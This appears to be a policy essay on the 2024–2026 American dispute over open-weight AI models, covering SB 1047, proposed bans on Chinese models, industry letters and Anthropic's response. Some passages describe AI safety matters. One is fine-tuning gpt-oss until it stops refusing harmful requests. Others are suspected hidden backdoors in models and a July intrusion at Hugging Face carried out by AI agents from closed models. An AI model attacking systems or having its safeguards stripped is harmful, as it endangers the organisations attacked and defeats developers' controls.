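The disagreement is partly about what people do with weights. Almost nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what the developer thinks, which supports Rozenshtein's position. But researchers do study weights and publish modified ones to make a point, and a licensing system would affect them too. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. This is sensible advice for a government that wants its rules to survive a challenge, because it could write them without waiting years for the courts to settle the question.

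The absence of documented catastrophic misuse would matter more in court than it did in NTIA's analysis. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test for rules not aimed at the content of speech, the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural", the Supreme Court's phrase in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). A company challenging a restriction would point out that nobody had documented a catastrophe. The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court gave weight to official predictions about terrorism without requiring proof of each link. Its case would be stronger if it also had test results showing what people can do with the model, measured against a threshold it had published beforehand. CAISI has begun to produce such results, but no agency has published a threshold.

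## The same argument in the policy disputes since the report

Legislators, companies and officials have argued about how much the absence of a catastrophe counts against restricting open weights, starting with a bill that was before California's legislature when NTIA published its report. No American court has yet had to decide the question, because no American government has required a licence to publish open weights.

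### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a CBRN weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling such harm. The bill did not single out open weights, but it made developers responsible for versions of their models that other people had modified cheaply, and developers of open-weight models cannot control those modifications. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the bill as a proposal to limit the distribution of open models.

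Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that his bill was skewed towards hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. This is a loose version of the same argument, since deepfakes already had victims and nobody had documented a catastrophe. But Wiener wanted to prevent a first catastrophe, so the lack of an earlier one was a weak objection on its own. He defended the bill by saying that it asked the largest developers to do the safety testing they had already promised. If it did only that, it needed little evidence to justify it. Its opponents thought it would do more, because fear of liability for other people's modifications might stop companies from publishing weights at all.

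Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His veto message did not cite NTIA's report, and he rejected the argument that regulators could wait because no catastrophe had been documented, writing that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it acts. He objected to the bill selecting models by cost and computing power, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. NTIA had called model size a crude measure for similar reasons. Newsom wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, which a regulator could provide through testing, without waiting for an attack.

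### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before the release.

The researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it stopped refusing them. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model could browse the web during this training. For cyberattacks, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system. They then compared its performance on tests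 of dangerous abilities with that of existing open and closed models.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in both fields under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might marginally increase biological capabilities compared with other open models but did not substantially advance them. On most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model that had received no malicious training came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues wrote that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

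OpenAI made the marginal-risk argument, but only after testing for the risk. Its comparison was also cautious in one respect, because the researchers measured a version of gpt-oss they had trained to do harm against other open models in their ordinary form. An attacker could fine-tune those models too, so gpt-oss probably added even less risk than the scores suggest. OpenAI also checked the model against a capability threshold that does not rise with each new release. That answers part of the objection to NTIA's test, although OpenAI chose the threshold itself and can revise it.

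The study did not measure uplift, because it tested the model, not people using it. Outsiders may also fine-tune the model more effectively than OpenAI did, with data OpenAI lacked or methods that did not exist yet. o3 was also no longer OpenAI's most capable system. In July 2025 the company had released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology as a precaution, so closed models may already have passed the level that gpt-oss stayed below. NTIA would have expected open models to reach that level later.

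### Proposals to bar Chinese models

By 2026 the strongest open models were Chinese, and people in Washington were arguing about whether Americans should be allowed to use them. In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a bill that would have banned imports of AI technology from China, among other things. The idea of a ban returned after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026.

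Reports differ on how close the government came to a ban. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the White House was considering putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*, relaying a Politico report, said that senior officials had discussed Chinese open-weight models on 20 July but had not seriously considered an outright ban. A White House official told reporters that until the administration announced a policy, all reports of one were "baseless speculation".

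The case for restrictions had little to do with catastrophic misuse. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model (training on its outputs) and of using American chips it was not supposed to have. Moonshot denied the accusations, according to GZERO Media, and several AI researchers doubted they were technically plausible. Other officials worried about dependence on China. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Chinese developers might have hidden backdoors in their models, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using the models.

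The harm Cotton feared would fall on the person using the model, so the record of criminal misuse of open weights is not evidence for or against it. He added that "auditing produces limited assurances", which makes his warning hard to refute, because a clean audit would not remove the suspicion. But his remedy was narrow. A government can decline to buy software without proving it dangerous, but it needs a stronger case to ban that software for everyone else.

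An Entity List designation probably would not cut off unlicensed American access to a company's models, although GZERO Media reported that it would in effect do so. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the list in January 2025, but Hugging Face, an American company, could still run Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026. The list restricts what Americans supply to a company, and downloading Z.ai's model doesn't require supplying Z.ai with anything.

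### The startups' letter of 22 July

Nearly 200 American startups wrote to the administration on 22 July, through the newly formed Little Tech Association, to oppose a ban. The association's members include the startup accelerator Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. It set out five principles, according to *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026), a report in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. The first is that American developers should remain free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough.

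Of the positions companies took that summer, this is the closest to the one GitHub and others had put to NTIA. It puts the burden of proof on the government, and the words "publication itself" mean that the government would have to show a marginal risk. This standard is easier to meet than NTIA's in that the government would not have to show that the risks substantially outweigh the benefits, but harder in that it would also have to rule out milder measures. The association did not need to claim that open weights had never caused serious harm, and Exame does not report that it made that claim.

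The association accepted extra requirements for Chinese models used in government systems or critical infrastructure, but argued that hosting a Chinese model in the United States or fine-tuning it should not by itself trigger them. It also argued that the government should concentrate on measures it can enforce, because people can very easily copy published weights across borders. This ease of copying is a good reason not to ban downloads of a model that is already public, and it is also the critics' main reason for wanting to test a model before its weights are released.

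The rest of the case was economic. The association cited a survey in which nearly half the responding founders connected with Y Combinator said they ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Nobody had checked this figure independently, and founders who depend on such models may have been more likely to answer. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported that Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, had told Politico that a ban would instantly kill hundreds of companies and would be "great for Anthropic".

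### The letter of 24 July

Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations published their own letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The original 25 included CrowdStrike, the security company whose account of attackers using Llama 2 was the source for the one specific crime in NTIA's report.

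Most of the letter concerns economics. The signatories argued that open weights let startups and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own, create competition among developers and cloud providers, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They appealed to American leadership throughout but never mentioned China. They conceded that there are safety risks but replied that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that closed models can also fail or be misused.

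The signatories did not claim in the letter that nobody had committed a catastrophe with an open model, that studies had found no uplift, or that the marginal risk was unproven. Their closest remark was that openness allows for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". This is compatible with NTIA's plan if a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm, but if only an actual attack can, protections would have to wait until people had been harmed. The letter does not specify which is meant, and some of its 235 signatories may well prefer different readings.

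*Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 paper, puts the burden of proof on developers instead. It proposes releasing models in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on "rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety". A developer with no evidence either way could publish freely under the startups' first principle but not under this proposal. Neither rule specifies how much testing counts as a demonstration, which might matter more in practice than who bears the burden of proof.

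Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) pointed out that the signatories had commercial reasons for their position. Nvidia benefits from every model that creates demand for its chips. OpenAI's interests are less simple because it sells access to closed models. In July its policy official Dean Ball had predicted that the government would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" for the companies that used them. Weber and Renbarger (2026), in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, suspected that he also wanted this. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the idea unacceptable. Days later OpenAI signed the letter, as did Google.

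### Hugging Face and the Chinese model

The best evidence for the claim about defenders came from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's security team had to work through a record of more than 17,000 events left by the attackers. According to *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026), an opinion article in Townhall, after closed models refused the work, the team used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the intrusion within hours while keeping the sensitive data on its own machines.

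People with different aims cited the incident. The Townhall article used it to argue against restrictions on open models in general. In a letter of 3 August published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators used it to criticise the administration for restricting American models without public standards. They wrote that Hugging Face "had to rely on a Chinese model" because American ones were unhelpful, and that unpredictable rules would lead more companies to do the same. They also correctly cited the attack as an example of the national security risks of advanced models, but the models that carried it out were closed.

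The incident shows that an open model can help a defender when closed models refuse, but not that open models help defenders more than attackers. Showing that would require counting cases of both, and attackers do not publish reports on the tools that helped them. Closed developers could also address the problem by giving verified security teams access to models with fewer safeguards. The Next Web reported that Anthropic already gives selected organisations early access to its cyber models through Project Glasswing. Such a programme helps a company only if it has joined before an attack begins, or if the developer can approve it within hours.

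GLM-5.2 had been public for about a month and was roughly four months behind the best closed models in cyber ability, so Hugging Face did not need the most capable model available. Restricting future open models above some level of ability would not have affected its investigation, but a ban on Chinese models would have stopped it. The example is a strong argument against that ban but a weak one against testing the most capable new models before release.

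In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that closed models' safeguards were easy to get around, so open weights added less risk than people supposed. In 2026 supporters of open weights complained that the safeguards were strict enough to stop a security team from doing its job. These claims are in tension, but both can be true, because a determined attacker will spend days looking for a way past a refusal, while a security team in the middle of an incident will switch to another tool. If so, the safeguards on closed models may hinder honest users more than the best attackers, and still stop plenty of less skilled attackers.

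### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic was the only leading American AI developer that did not sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

Amodei's greatest worry was that authoritarian governments would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for war or repression. This risk does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China's army keeps to itself. His second worry was misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks, along with models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thought open weights potentially present a higher risk of these harms than closed ones,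 for much the same reasons that NTIA had given. But he thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

This is a better argument against the ban than the absence of a catastrophe, because it would still hold after one. If somebody used Kimi K3 in an attack that killed thousands, the ban might seem more urgent politically, but forbidding American startups to use the model would do nothing to prevent the next attack.

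Instead of a ban, Amodei wanted tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought tests should settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He was pessimistic, at least about biology, because sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while a defence against a new pandemic takes years to deploy.

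In the body of his statement, Amodei gave no example of anyone misusing an open-weight model. He did not need one, since his argument was about what future models will be able to do. There is still little evidence for the biological part of his argument. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found that 2025 models gave at most modest help to people working in a well-equipped laboratory. Like most of NTIA's commenters, Amodei did not say which test result would make a model too dangerous to publish.

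Amodei acknowledged that the testing he proposed would have to be global and include even the Chinese Communist Party, which he thought possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. Until China takes part, mandatory testing would delay American open models but not Chinese ones from companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, the result that the signatories of the July letter said they wanted to avoid. Whether the delay would matter depends on its length, and the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 took only a week.

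Anthropic declined to support a ban that would have helped its business, and it conceded in the statement much of what the other companies wrote about competition. This weakens the suspicion, voiced by several founders, that it wants to protect its business. Mandatory testing could still favour large developers that can afford it, though Amodei wanted to exempt less capable models entirely, including those of startups and universities.

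### Rules for conduct

JP Schnapper-Casteras, a lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy think tank, also responded to the proposed ban, arguing that the government should regulate "conduct, not code". Prosecutors can pursue people who use fraudulent accounts to extract a model's outputs or who steal trade secrets, officials can control chips, and agencies can decline to buy particular products, all without forbidding anyone to run published weights. He also asked how a ban would apply to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a model improved by an American startup and hosted by someone in Europe.

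Schnapper-Casteras compared the proposal with the campaigns against encryption in the 1990s and Bitcoin around 2021. In his account, officials found a misuse, treated the technology itself as the threat and tried to ban it too soon. He wrote that his point "is not that emerging technology is harmless". He is also general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so he had a stake in the outcome too.

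Rules for conduct suit most of the complaints about Chinese developers, which concern copying, fraud and smuggled chips, but they are less suited to catastrophic misuse. Making or using a biological weapon is already a serious crime, and punishment is unlikely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or works for a hostile government. To prevent this kind of harm, the government has to act before the attack, as NTIA's template would have allowed.

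### Where the old argument survives

*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, contains the clearest recent statement that open models are not yet dangerous. Cato wrote that the greater risk "right now" is "not a security risk" but the damage to innovation and liberty if the government favours one kind of model. Establishing this would require estimates of both risks, and the lack of documented catastrophes gives only a loose upper limit on the security risk. Cato did accept that concerns about cybersecurity in general, and about Chinese models in some infrastructure, may be valid.

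Supporters of open weights had reasons to rely on the argument less than in 2024. A ban aimed at China's influence does not depend on a catastrophe having happened, so pointing out that none has does not answer it. The administration had also promised to support open models, so their defenders no longer had to persuade it that the risk was unproven, and instead had to show that Chinese models were useful enough to keep.

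Their new arguments also weaken the old one. The Townhall article cites Georgia Tech research that open models reach about 90% of the performance of closed ones at release and close the rest of the gap within about 13 weeks, compared with 27 weeks a year earlier. It also puts the price of open models at $0.23 per million tokens (fragments of text), compared with $1.86 for closed ones. These figures make a good commercial case, but the rapid improvement of open models is also the best reason to distrust a record built up with older ones. The 13-week figure probably reflects general benchmarks, so it should not replace the longer UK AISI and CAISI estimates for dangerous abilities.

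People who favour restrictions have changed their argument less, and still rely mainly on what the models could do. In *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, Rogin and Frankel described the worry that almost anyone can now download advanced systems, many with few safeguards, and that these could meaningfully assist attacks. They described no attack in which an open model had done so. Closed models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, the incident Washington discussed most that summer, and both sides could cite it.

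Some proposals try to combine the benefits of open release with safety testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protecting leading American developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In exchange, they would commit to releasing open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan aims to increase the number of American open models, but a developer could not publish one merely because nobody had shown it to be dangerous. The institute admitted that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

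### The autumn of 2026

In September The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported progress on a bill that would encourage the adoption of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Senator Cotton, who wanted to keep Chinese models away from the government, had also asked the administration to nurture an American open ecosystem, so even he did not object to open weights as such.

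In its November report on Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security found that the risks were growing as the models became more capable, and cautioned that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, thought this passage "a bit handwavy", since any AI system has risks that are hard to detect. He was more impressed by what companies told the committee. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, said that it treated the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checked that nobody had altered the model files. Uren thought the greater danger was that American companies would fail to offer a good and cheap alternative. Precautions like DoorDash's protect a company from a faulty model, but they do nothing about a criminal who wants the model to be harmful.

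Practical questions that do not depend on whether a catastrophe has happened also got more attention. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies*, a Lawfare article of 4 November, what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect countries that want control over their own technology. Just Security published a related argument that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine which country leads, because developers around the world now share and adapt open models.

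The Chinese government may settle part of the American dispute itself. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that Beijing had announced draft export controls, a possible sign that it was moving away from its long support for open models. Xi Jinping praised open source in a speech the day after Kimi K3 came out, but The Wire China (2026) noted that he also warned about AI in that speech and suggested that limits might now be necessary. If Chinese developers stop publishing their best models, American policymakers will have more time to act even without a US restriction, though anyone who has a copy of the GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 weights will still be able to use them.
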